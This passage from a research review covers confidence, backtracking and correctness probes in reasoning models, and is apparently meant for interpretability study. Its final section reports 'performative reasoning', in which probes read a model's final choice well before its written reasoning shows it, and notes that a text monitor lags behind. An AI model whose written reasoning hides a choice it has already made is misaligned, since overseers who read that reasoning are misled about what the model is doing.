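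This asymmetry would be expected if confidence came first and influenced the choice of the next word. A simpler explanation is that the commitment vector mainly promotes particular output words. Such a vector would not be expected to change a confidence score, whatever the order of the computation. When the researchers translated the vectors into the words they most promote, Olmo's commitment vector gave "However" and "But" in one direction and the beginning of the marker that ends the trace in the other. Its confidence vector gave "flawless" and "perfected" in one direction and "questionable" and "uncertain" in the other.

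### What the controls rule out

Cheng and colleagues tested three ways in which the result might be trivial.

- **The wording of the question.** They also asked for confidence from 1 to 100 and as "low", "medium" or "high". The three versions ranked the answers almost identically and produced vectors with similar effects.
- **The next word itself.** The confidence question might simply elicit the probability of backtracking. A vector fitted directly to that probability steered backtracking more strongly than the confidence vector did, but it had little effect on stated confidence. The two are therefore different directions.
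- **Position in the trace.** Confidence tends to rise as a trace goes on, so the vector might encode "late" and "early". The researchers rebuilt it from high- and low-confidence answers at matched positions. This removed 83% of the difference in position and kept 89% of the effect on backtracking.

None of these controls rules out that the vector may encode a more general contrast between approval and doubt. "But" is a natural word after any doubtful remark, so a vector for doubt about anything might have the same effect. Comparing it with a vector fitted to praise and criticism of unrelated things would help settle this.

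### From the next word to the whole trace

A model can keep reasoning without writing a backtracking word such as "Wait". Adding the confidence vector to one hidden state, at answers that the model had originally followed with a backtracking word, lowered the probability of such a word by 48 to 71 percentage points. But it raised the share of traces that ended within the next 128 tokens by only 10 to 26 points.

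Changing the text increased stopping more than steering did. Appending a confident restatement of the answer raised the share by 16 to 44 points. Even the neutral sentence "So the answer is X" raised it by 18 points in Qwen, slightly more than steering did. Restating an answer seems to make the model more likely to stop, however confident the sentence sounds. But subtracting the vector at the last answer was a more reliable way to keep models reasoning than using hedged sentences.

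In a more realistic test, the researchers steered every token after an intermediate answer. For each model, they report the steering strengths that worked best. They measured changes in the number of tokens and further answers only on continuations from earlier answers in the trace, but the accuracy changes also include continuations from the last answer.

| Model | $\alpha$ | Tokens | Further answers | Accuracy (points) |
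|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | +0.75 | −1,906 | −6.2 | −0.6 |
| Olmo | −0.25 | +3,472 | +6.0 | +0.2 |
| Qwen | +0.25 | −618 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Qwen | −0.25 | +2,183 | +4.9 | −0.7 |
| R1-Distill | +0.5 | −1,446 | −4.4 | 0.0 |
| R1-Distill | −0.1 | +1,877 | +3.3 | −1.2 |

Adding confidence shortened the rest of the trace by 1,323 tokens on average, and subtracting it lengthened the rest by 2,511. The models broke down outside a limited range of $\alpha$. With $\alpha = -0.5$, Qwen wrote almost 20,000 extra tokens and lost 41 points of accuracy. With $\alpha = +0.75$, its traces became longer instead of shorter.

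The small changes in accuracy hide a trade-off. The researchers looked at wrong answers to problems that the model had solved later in the same trace or on another attempt. Without steering, models corrected 16–17% of these answers. Adding confidence lowered the figure to 11–15%, and subtracting confidence raised it to 18–19%. These differences are in the direction the view predicts, but each rests on only about 60 wrong answers per model.

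Finally, they steered from the first token with $\alpha = 0.1$, as would be necessary if the answer positions were unknown. Traces became 8 to 20% shorter. Accuracy fell by 2.3 points for Olmo, 0.4 for Qwen and 1.2 for R1-Distill, but only Olmo's loss clearly exceeded noise. Steering only after 5,000 tokens recovered most of the lost accuracy, but shortened traces by only 3 to 10%.

### How much the natural signal does

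Steering a model to increase its activation along this direction is enough to reduce backtracking, but this doesn't show how much ordinary variation in confidence determines what an unsteered model does.

The rank correlations between stated confidence and stopping (0.15 across all intermediate answers and 0.22 within a trace) are weak even relative to their maximum. If a share $p$ of intermediate answers are the last in their trace, the highest possible value is about

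$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}.$$

Of the 67,184 answers, 8,874 were last answers, so $p$ is 0.13 and the maximum possible correlation is 0.59 overall and 0.57 within a trace. The observed correlations are therefore about a quarter and two-fifths of these maximums. In traces that ended with a wrong answer, the correlation across all answers was only 0.01.

Cheng and colleagues can reply that stated confidence is a crude measure of the internal signal. They also measured how far each unsteered hidden state lies along the confidence vector, and in both Olmo and Qwen this tracked the decision to stop. On the balanced test set, where the highest possible correlation is 0.87, it correlated with stopping at 0.49 in Olmo and 0.64 in Qwen, compared with 0.33 and 0.26 for stated confidence on the same answers. In traces with wrong answers, the hidden-state measure still correlated with stopping, at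 0.36 and 0.58.

In R1-Distill the correlation was zero, although the vector changed this model's backtracking the most. Steering along a direction can therefore have a strong effect even if the direction doesn't predict when the model normally stops. The signal did correlate with the probability of a backtracking word in all three models (−0.46 in R1-Distill), so it may affect how R1-Distill continues more than whether it continues. The researchers note that Olmo and Qwen were trained by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, while R1-Distill learned by imitation. Perhaps reinforcement learning strengthens the link between confidence and stopping, but three models are too few to tell.

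Models also sometimes stop without being confident. Cheng and colleagues observed traces that end with the model commenting on how long it has spent and settling for its current answer. They suggest that high confidence may be sufficient for commitment but not necessary.

They also say that their results do not guarantee that models naturally use the direction as much as steering does, citing *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026). That paper proves, under certain assumptions, that a steered hidden state almost surely matches no state that a real prompt would produce. On its own, this is a weak objection. Possible prompts form a countable set, so almost any continuous change, however small, will miss the states they produce. The size of the change matters more, and in the single-token tests it was as large as the hidden state itself.

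### Whether stated confidence reports an existing estimate

The method also assumes that the appended sentence draws out an estimate the model already has. If the model estimates its confidence only when prompted, the vector might describe something that doesn't affect its normal reasoning.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, which answered trivia questions without a reasoning trace. Steering at the line break just after the answer changed the confidence the model later stated. This effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25, while steering where the model states its confidence worked best in layers 30 to 35. Copying the line-break state from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, even though the question and answer were unchanged.

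They also prevented the reporting position from attending to the question and answer. This changed the stated confidence in about 10% of cases, no more than a control did. Preventing it from attending to the line break changed the stated confidence in 21% of cases, though only with a short prompt that left few other routes for the information. The model therefore seems to estimate its confidence as it answers and retrieve that estimate when asked. The hidden state at the line break accounted for 38% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10% for the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

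These results support using stated confidence to find an internal signal. The evidence from reasoning models is more limited. In Magistral Small, which wrote a trace before its final answer, the copying experiments gave similar results, but erasing the state at the line break had no clear effect, apparently because the trace held the same information in many places. The experiment also covered only the final answer, not the intermediate ones.

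### Whether confidence drives behaviour outside reasoning traces

Deciding whether to answer a question resembles deciding whether to commit to an answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. A model's confidence in the first round predicted whether it abstained in the second. For GPT-4o, confidence had about ten times the effect of any other predictor the researchers tried, including question difficulty.

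They then steered Gemma with a difference-in-means vector. Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% at the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% at the strongest push towards high confidence. The largest push was only 6% of the length of the hidden state, so the worry about unnatural states applies less to this result.

A different weakness of the vector is that it partly encodes the choice it is meant to explain. To build it, the researchers compared questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining. They attribute 67% of the steering effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the answers, but that shift is nearly the same thing as the outcome. The prediction from the first round is cleaner evidence, because they measured confidence before abstaining was an option.

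Revising an answer is even closer to backtracking. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma answered trivia questions, judged its own answers and then had a chance to change them. It accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. When it rejected a wrong answer, it changed the answer 97% of the time, compared with 27% when it had accepted the wrong answer.

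A probe at the line break after the answer predicted these verdicts with an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.91 for the best combination of stated confidence, token probabilities and actual correctness. To test whether this signal affects the verdicts, the researchers scrambled the answer, which almost eliminated error detection, and then restored the original state at the line break alone. This recovered about 74% of the lost ability, so the signal is sufficient for much of the behaviour. No single copy of it is necessary, however. Erasing only the line-break state changed nothing, because the last token of the answer carried the same information.

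Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reasoning models have learned to act on this signal at intermediate answers and that it triggers backtracking, but they did not test this on reasoning traces. The abstention study also leaves open whether confidence controls backtracking.

The evidence is weaker when researchers do not ask models about confidence or correctness. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, had models play a game in which they could answer a question or pass it to a teammate whose record they had seen. A model that used its own confidence would pass along the questions it was likely to get wrong. After adjusting for visible signs of difficulty, such as the question's topic and length, Ackerman found that these choices correlated at most 0.3 with whether the model had earlier answered correctly, and up to almost 0.5 with how evenly it had spread its probability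 over the answer options. The signs of difficulty often predicted the choices at least as well as either measure. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the newer ones tended to do better.

### Confidence and correctness

Cheng and colleagues fitted their vector to models' stated confidence, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained their probe on whether answers were correct. The two measures can differ when a model is confident in a wrong answer. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports that in models trained specifically to predict their own accuracy, part of the confidence they learned to express still reflected how concentrated their beliefs were over the possible answers. Those beliefs can be as concentrated on a wrong answer as on a right one.

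The abstention study separates confidence from correctness more directly. Kumaran and colleagues took the information about correctness in Gemma's hidden states and removed what two measures of confidence already captured. The remainder predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.51, no better than guessing. Gemma's choices followed its confidence, with no sign that it had separate access to whether it was right. However, a probe for correctness reached an AUROC of only 0.59 at that point, so there was little such information to find.

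If reasoning models behave the same way, both views could be partly right. A model could backtrack or commit based on its internal confidence without using the additional correctness information that a probe can extract. To test this, researchers could steer a model along the correctness probe's direction after removing the part it shares with the confidence vector. If backtracking changed, the model would be responding to something in the correctness signal beyond confidence.

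## The view that the probes read difficulty rather than correctness

Models solve easy problems more often than hard ones, so a probe that detects only difficulty can still predict which answers are right. A probe could also rely on signs that a problem is familiar, or on wording that tends to accompany mistakes. Its predictions would still be useful, but they wouldn't show that the model had evaluated its answer.

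*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) separates information about the question, such as its topic and format, from information about the model, such as whether it has the knowledge to answer. Neither kind changes between two attempts at the same problem, so a probe needs information about the attempt itself to tell 28 from 24 in the invented trace.

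### How a probe can reach 0.81 without judging an answer

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 problems once each. It gets 90% of the 500 easy ones right and 30% of the 500 hard ones.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 450 | 50 |
| Hard problems | 150 | 350 |

A probe that detects only whether a problem is easy or hard might score every easy problem 0.9 and every hard one 0.3. Computing its AUROC on 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones means comparing each right answer with each wrong one, which makes 240,000 pairs.

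- In 450 × 350 = 157,500 pairs, the right answer is to an easy problem and the wrong one to a hard problem. The probe ranks these correctly.
- In 450 × 50 + 150 × 350 = 75,000 pairs, both problems are equally hard. The scores tie, and a tie counts as half.
- In 150 × 50 = 7,500 pairs, the right answer is to the hard problem, and the probe ranks the pair wrongly.

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{157{,}500 + \tfrac12 \times 75{,}000}{240{,}000} \approx 0.81$$

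The probe is also perfectly calibrated, since 90% of the answers it scores at 0.9 are right. But if the model attempts one hard problem twice and succeeds once, both attempts get 0.3, so the scores don't distinguish the right answer from the wrong one, and the probe's AUROC within a problem is 0.5.

Bulut expresses the same point as a formula:

$$\text{AUROC} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}},$$

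where $\lambda$ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers are to the same problem. With one attempt per problem $\lambda$ is zero, so the overall figure contains no comparison between attempts. If $\lambda$ is 1%, improving the within-problem AUROC from 0.5 to a perfect 1 adds only 0.005 to the total.

Difficulty alone can produce very high scores on real data. Bulut scored each of 192,315 public DeepSeek-R1 answers by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem succeeded, though most problems had only one other attempt. These scores predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.873 without using the trace, which is within the range reported for hidden-state probes. Probes don't have access to the results of other attempts, so the calculation shows how high a score difficulty could produce but doesn't show that probes depend on it.

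### Prediction from the question alone

If difficulty matters, a probe should be able to predict success before the model has written anything. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on hidden states at the end of the prompt. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the AUROC averaged 0.84 over three mathematics datasets, compared with 0.64 for a classifier based on the words in the question and 0.61 for the question's length alone. Zhang and colleagues' probe for Llama-8B also scored 0.84 on MATH. The models and problems differ, but a probe can evidently reach that level when there is no answer to judge.

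When a model reasons for longer, the question is a weaker predictor of whether its answer will be correct. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, has three levels of reasoning effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted whether the most common of its five answers to a question would be right.

| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | Linear probe (AUROC) | Nonlinear probe (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
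| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

A linear probe on a model that reasons at length may therefore rely less on difficulty than the worked example suggests. But the nonlinear probe recovers much of the loss at high effort, so some of the information may still be there in a different form.

Predictions made from the question alone can also reflect something specific to the model. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne et al., 2025) found a direction in the hidden states that separates the trivia questions a model will answer correctly from those it won't. The paper compared this direction with classifiers given only an embedding of the question from a separate OpenAI model. The best of these classifiers did slightly better on trivia, but the direction did better on new questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals. Neither method predicted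 success well on GSM8K. For factual questions, the hidden states seem to contain some information about what the model knows, beyond what the wording reveals.

### How models represent difficulty

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on 60 models to predict problems' difficulty ratings. The ratings for problems from the AMC, an American school mathematics contest, came from students' results. The best probe, on a Llama model fine-tuned on R1's traces, made predictions that had a rank correlation of 0.88 with these ratings (1 would mean an identical order). For GSM8K, where the ratings came from language models' results, the best correlation was 0.58. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) also describes a linear direction for human-rated difficulty.

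AMC and GSM8K contain different problems, which could explain part of that gap. Lugoloobi and colleagues avoided this by predicting both human difficulty and a model's own success rate on the same AMC problems. The correlations were 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for success rate. The success rates are noisier labels, since they come from as few as five attempts. Even so, probes trained on GPT-OSS's own results predicted its failures better than the human ratings did. Models therefore encode how hard people find a problem and, less clearly, something about their own chances of solving it.

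Even on the sceptical view, a signal for "problems this model tends to fail" is a limited form of self-knowledge, like the one Kadavath and colleagues trained models to express. But the signal is the same for every attempt at a problem, so the model can't use it to decide whether to accept the answer it has just written.

Difficulty representations can also affect behaviour. When Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B towards "easy", it solved more problems and wrote less, largely because it no longer repeated itself until it hit the token limit. Cheng and colleagues' confidence vector also shortens traces. If the high-confidence answers used to build it tend to come from easier problems, part of the vector could represent how easy the problem seems instead of confidence in the answer.

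### David's prediction after four tokens

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, reports that correctness is predictable almost as soon as reasoning begins. David gave Qwen3-8B 1,500 MATH problems, half from the two easiest of the dataset's five difficulty levels and half from the two hardest, and trained linear probes to predict correctness from the last-layer hidden states after a fixed number of tokens. After four tokens, the AUROC was 0.84. David interprets this as a self-assessment that comes before the written reasoning.

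The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, which is close to the worked example. With equal numbers of both, the same calculation gives a probe that detects only the difficulty group an AUROC of

$$\frac12 + \frac12\left(\frac{0.851}{0.851+0.321} - \frac{0.149}{0.149+0.679}\right) \approx 0.77.$$

A probe that detected only the group would therefore achieve most of David's improvement over guessing. The real probe detected more than the group, since its AUROC was 0.77 among the easy problems and 0.72 among the hard ones. But each group covers two levels and many topics, and the model attempted each problem only once, so the extra information could be a finer measure of difficulty.

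David also compared the probe with two other measures, the uncertainty of the next token and the length of the trace so far. Together, these measures reached at most 0.59 after eight tokens, more than 0.21 below the probe. But neither uses the question, so the comparison doesn't test whether the probe reads difficulty.

The 512-token limit creates another problem, because 566 traces were still unfinished when they reached it. If David counted them as wrong, the probe was partly predicting which problems need long solutions.

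David's warning about selection applies to any study that compares a probe at different token counts. In this experiment, the probe performed worse at later positions, but its accuracy stayed nearly constant within each difficulty group. Easy problems finish early, so only harder ones remain at 256 or 512 tokens, and the overall drop need not mean that the signal fades. Researchers need to check that the same problems are present at every token count.

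### Right and wrong attempts at the same problem

Comparing answers at the same difficulty level partly controls for difficulty. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) did this for three models and the five levels of MATH. The probes' AUROC hardly changed with the level, and it exceeded that of the model's own judgement by 0.02 to 0.19 in all 15 combinations of model and level. The probes therefore detect more than the official difficulty level. Problems at one level can still differ in how hard they are for a particular model, so a stricter test compares attempts at the same problem.

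Bulut applied this test to a close reconstruction of David's experiment, using public data with 256 attempts by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at each of 128 MATH problems. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) applied it to Ouro, a small model that runs its layers four times for each token, and used only attempts that had not yet stated an answer. In both studies, the probes read a fixed number of tokens, so they could not simply detect the length of the finished trace.

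| Study and model | Problems | Tokens read | AUROC across problems | AUROC within a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulut, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH | 4 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Bulut, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH | 16 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Kirin, Ouro-RLTT | Logic | 48 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Kirin, Ouro-RLTT | GSM8K | 96 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Kirin, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | Logic | 32 | 0.65 | 0.57 |

Bulut's probe matched David's at four tokens but was no better than chance at telling correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem. This is strong evidence that the early signal in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is about the problem rather than the attempt. Bulut's reconstruction is less convincing for later positions, because its overall AUROC collapsed by 16 tokens, while David's stayed at around 0.8 past 100 tokens. The models differ, and David's shorter token limit may also have contributed to the gap.

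A probe trained on many problems may learn difficulty and miss a weaker signal about whether a particular attempt is correct. Bulut therefore subtracted each problem's average hidden state and trained a new probe. It was still at chance after four tokens, reached 0.56 after 32, and stayed between 0.52 and 0.54 after that. Separate probes for each problem found a strong early signal in only three of the 22 problems tested. In two of those three, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning. Those two probes had apparently detected this kind of failure, which was already visible in the first few words.

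Ouro-RLTT's logic result is the main exception in the table. The probe scored the right attempt higher in 74% of 73 pairs. Timing seems to explain much of this. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong attempt usually reached its answer sooner. The probe chose correctly in 76% of the pairs where that happened, but in only 52% of the others. Kirin suggests that the model may be hurrying towards a wrong answer. That is information about the attempt rather than a judgement of its answer, because there was no answer yet. The other two Ouro results are compatible with guessing.

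Early tokens are also a poor place to look for a judgement of correctness. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how concentrated a model's next-token probabilities are, which depends on the last-layer hidden state. In all five reasoning models they tested, this measure distinguished between questions better than it distinguished right from wrong attempts at the same question. With GPT-OSS-20B, it was close to chance at distinguishing attempts. Information about difficulty appeared early, while information about correctness was concentrated near the end. In four of the models, the final-answer tokens best separated right from wrong attempts. Bulut's results for the first 512 tokens therefore don't establish what a probe detects at an intermediate answer.

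Yuan and colleagues made a same-problem comparison on complete solutions, where, as Bulut notes, some of the differences were very small.

### Choosing among attempts

A probe that detects only difficulty would give every answer to the same problem the same score, so it couldn't help a model choose between them. If a probe does help with that choice, this is evidence that it detects something besides difficulty.

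*Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues, 2025) introduced LiLaVe, which reads hidden states from the last 16 tokens of a solution at five layers. It scores each of these 80 states with a set of decision trees and averages the results. For Llama 3.1 8B, a model without reasoning training, LiLaVe's AUROC was 0.86 on GSM8K and 0.88 on a MATH test set, compared with 0.78 and 0.67 for the best measure based on token probabilities. These figures come from comparing answers across problems, so differences in difficulty may have inflated them.

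The researchers then sampled up to 16 solutions per problem and weighted each solution's vote by its score. Suppose two solutions give the answer 28, with scores of 0.3 and 0.4, and one gives 24, with a score of 0.9. 28 wins an ordinary majority vote, but 24 wins the weighted vote by 0.9 to 0.7. If the scores reflected only difficulty, all three would be equal and the two methods would agree.

Weighted voting beat majority voting on all four datasets, by the most on MATH and only slightly on two sets of altered GSM8K problems. Choosing the solution with the highest score worked less well, and with many samples it did worse than majority voting. Piotrowski and colleagues suggest that drawing more samples produces more wrong solutions that the probe scores highly.

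Some of LiLaVe's success may come from spotting garbled solutions. The researchers sampled at temperature 1, which makes the model's word choices fairly random. In a separate test on GSM8K, a probe's AUROC rose from 0.79 on solutions sampled at temperature 0 to 0.91 at temperature 1.1, and the researchers suspect that random sampling produces errors that are easier to detect. They also used LiLaVe to decide which problems should get extra samples. This also saved computation, but a probe for difficulty could do the same.

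*ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025; published at ACL 2026) evaluates individual steps as well as whole solutions. Its probe is a small transformer, with fewer than 10 million parameters, that reads the hidden states of every layer and averages its results over a step. The probe's labels come from a language model that sees the correct final answer and marks each step right or wrong.

They used the probe to choose among ten solutions to each problem, or five for planning tasks. The table shows average accuracy across eight datasets for Qwen3-8B and five for Qwen3-1.7B. The separate verifiers are language models trained to check reasoning, and the table shows the best of them.

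| How the answer is chosen | Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode off | Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A single attempt | 59.8% | 52.8% |
| Hidden-state probe | 62.3% | 60.6% |
| Best separate verifier | 61.5% | 63.0% |
| Perfect choice | 72.1% | 83.4% |

The Qwen3-8B figure is for a probe trained on the model's own step labels. In both cases the probe recovered roughly a fifth to a quarter of the possible improvement, which difficulty alone can't explain. But for the model in reasoning mode, choosing by average token probability also gave 60.6%. On one set of science questions, the hidden-state probe lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 45.9%, while token probability raised it to 59.7%.

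Ni and colleagues also tested the probe during generation. At each step, Qwen3-8B wrote five possible next steps for each of five partial solutions and kept the five highest-scoring results. All the candidates were for the same problem, and many shared their earlier steps. The best version of the probe averaged 76.6% accuracy, against 71.6% for the best separate verifier. On MATH, however, the versions that read hidden states reached only 84 to 87%, while a single ordinary attempt reached 92.4%.

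### Whether the text is enough

Even when a probe can distinguish two attempts, the useful information may be visible in what the model wrote. Kirin trained a text classifier, DeBERTa, on the same opening tokens as Ouro's hidden-state probe. On the first set of logic questions, the classifier's AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.76 for the probe. On the second set, it separated attempts at the same question about as well as the probe (0.72 against 0.74). A much simpler classifier based on word frequencies did as well at this.

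Piotrowski and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B read solutions written by Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. A LiLaVe probe on Llama's hidden states then predicted whether those solutions were correct.

| Dataset | Probe on Phi, which wrote the solution | Probe on Llama, which only read it |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GSM-Symbolic, harder version | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Linear equations | 0.96 | 0.94 |
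| MATH | 0.93 | 0.91 |

Llama had no access to Phi's processing, yet its hidden states predicted Phi's success almost as well as Phi's own did. Most of the signal in these finished solutions is therefore available to a model that didn't write them. The result doesn't show that the probes detect only difficulty, because Llama's hidden states could also reflect mistakes in the text. The same-problem comparison is needed to separate the two explanations.

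### Transfer to new kinds of problem

A probe that has learned wording cues specific to one dataset should fail on others. How well LiLaVe transfers depends heavily on its training data. Its AUROC was 0.87 on linear equations and 0.84 on MATH after training on GSM8K, but 0.72 on GSM8K and only 0.53 on linear equations after training on MATH. Zhang and colleagues' probes also transferred well in some cases and barely in others.

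Ni and colleagues' probe generalised more widely. They trained it only on mathematics, then used it to find wrong steps in Qwen3-8B's planning and general-knowledge answers. The best version of the probe scored 0.67, compared with 0.60 for the best separate verifier and 0.37 for random scoring.

This transfer makes dataset-specific wording an unlikely explanation for the whole signal, but it is only weak evidence against the difficulty explanation, because a general representation of difficulty would also transfer and wrong steps are more common in hard problems. Choosing among attempts in a new domain is a more informative test. The gains there were smaller. The same version of the probe raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on planning and general-knowledge tasks from 43.3% to 45.8%.

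### What survives the controls

The strongest evidence for a signal beyond difficulty comes from complete attempts by Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-1.7B. Only Qwen3-1.7B was in reasoning mode, and its probe had no overall advantage over token probabilities. The signal beyond difficulty is large enough to improve the choice between answers, but much weaker than the AUROCs across problems suggest. It may also consist mostly of clues that another reader could find in the text.

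Before an answer appears, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's hidden states contain very little correctness signal after accounting for question difficulty. Ouro-RLTT has a clearer remaining signal on logic questions, but it mostly tracks how soon the model will answer.

None of these results measures how much of the correctness signal remains, after controlling for difficulty, at the intermediate answers of the six models in Zhang and colleagues' study. Bulut predicts that the reported advantage would shrink substantially if the study added a baseline that uses only the question and compared right and wrong answers to the same problem. That comparison would need many traces per problem, since a single trace rarely contains both a right and a wrong answer. It would also have to match answers by their position in the trace, because wrong answers may come later, and a probe could then detect the length of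 the search instead of the mistake.

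## Whether the signal is there before the model commits to an answer

Early in a trace, hidden states contain little information about whether the attempt will succeed beyond how hard the problem is. They may still contain the answer the model is going to give, and several studies recover that answer long before the model states it. Being able to read the answer early does not establish that the model has already committed to it, or that the model already represents it as correct.

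To show that a model has settled on an answer partway through its reasoning, a researcher would have to cut off or alter the rest of the trace and find that the answer stays the same. Even then, the model's hidden states might not encode whether that answer is right.

Most studies of timing test only whether the answer can be read from the hidden states, not whether its correctness can be. Zhang and colleagues' probe predicts whether an answer will be correct before the model writes it, but its early success may reflect how difficult the question is.

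### Reading the final choice from part of a trace

The most detailed timing study is *Reasoning Theater*, by Siddharth Boppana and colleagues at Harvard and Goodfire, an interpretability company. They tested DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mainly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, which usually take several steps to answer.

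At each point in a trace, the researchers predicted the model's final choice in three ways:

- An attention probe reads one layer's hidden states up to that point. They trained it on MMLU traces cut at random places and used the same probe on GPQA-Diamond.
- Forced answering cuts the trace, inserts the beginning of an answer and records the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D.
- A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads only the words so far. It names the choice the model seems to be heading for, or returns "N/A" if the text doesn't show one. Its instructions forbid it to solve the question.

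If the probe and forced answering recover the model's choice well before the monitor does, the model is still writing as though it were undecided. The researchers call this performative reasoning.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the first steps, and the monitor caught up later. In one trace, about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe gave option B a probability above 90% from the start, and this did not change as the model went through all four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved at similar rates.

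The researchers quantified the contrast by comparing how fast the methods improve over a trace. If the probe's accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.95 and the monitor's from 0.45 to 0.95, the difference between the two rises (0.1 and 0.5) is 0.4. A difference near zero means that additional text helps both about equally.

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
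|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is strong for R1 and much weaker for GPT-OSS. The probe was trained on MMLU, which could have made it less accurate on GPQA-Diamond, but forced answering needs no training and gives the same pattern.

The measure has two weaknesses. It compares rates of improvement, so a probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout would score zero. It also depends on the monitor's instructions, which are to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. Part of the gap on MMLU therefore arises because the model can answer from memory while the monitor is discouraged from doing so.

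### Where in the trace the answer is readable

Individual hidden states mostly do not reveal the final choice. On R1's MMLU traces, a linear probe that read one token at a time averaged 31.9% accuracy over all positions, close to the chance rate of about 28%, while the attention probe averaged 88.0%. The researchers infer that the model updates its choice at particular tokens instead of encoding it in every state. An attention probe can find those tokens, which may include tokens in the question. The correctness probes in earlier sections mostly read a single state, but usually one where the model had just stated an answer.

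As a control, the researchers trained the attention probe on random labels, and it scored 28.2%. They take this to show that the probe reads out information instead of solving the questions itself. The control is weak because random labels contain nothing that could help any probe on new questions.

Smaller models show less performative reasoning on the same questions. Among the R1-Distill models based on Qwen, the probe's average accuracy rose from 55.4% at 1.5 billion parameters to 73.4% at 32 billion. For the smallest model, accuracy began near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the trace. A small model probably stores fewer of the relevant facts and has more to work out. The comparison with R1 itself is harder to interpret, since the smaller models were trained to imitate R1's reasoning traces.

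Recall can't help with some problems, such as the parity task in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). A model has to decide whether a digit occurs an even or an odd number of times in a sequence. The researchers trained small networks to predict the final answer from single hidden states. After Qwen3-32B had counted all but the last digit, the networks assigned the right prediction a probability of 0.51, no better than chance. After the last digit, they assigned it 0.94. The whole sequence was in the prompt from the start, but the model had to count through it before the networks could reliably predict the answer.

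Xu and colleagues found early signals on knowledge and common-sense questions, but on almost all of their tasks the early prediction was less accurate than the answer the model gave when told not to reason. An answer that can be read early may therefore be little more than the model's first guess.

### Confidence, backtracking and early exit

If models wrote "Wait" just as often when their answer was never in doubt, backtracking would not be a sign of real uncertainty. To test this, *Reasoning Theater* had the monitor mark backtracks, sudden realisations and reconsiderations. It then picked out R1's high-confidence traces on MMLU, in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or above throughout. These made up 215 of 522 traces.

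| Turning points per step | High-confidence traces | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.053 | 0.096 |

Turning points are about half as common when the probe is confident throughout. This is weaker than the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large belief shifts. At these rates, a 100-step R1 trace would still contain two turning points if the probe were confident throughout, compared with four or five otherwise. High-confidence traces probably come from easier questions, so the difference may show only that models reconsider less on easy questions.

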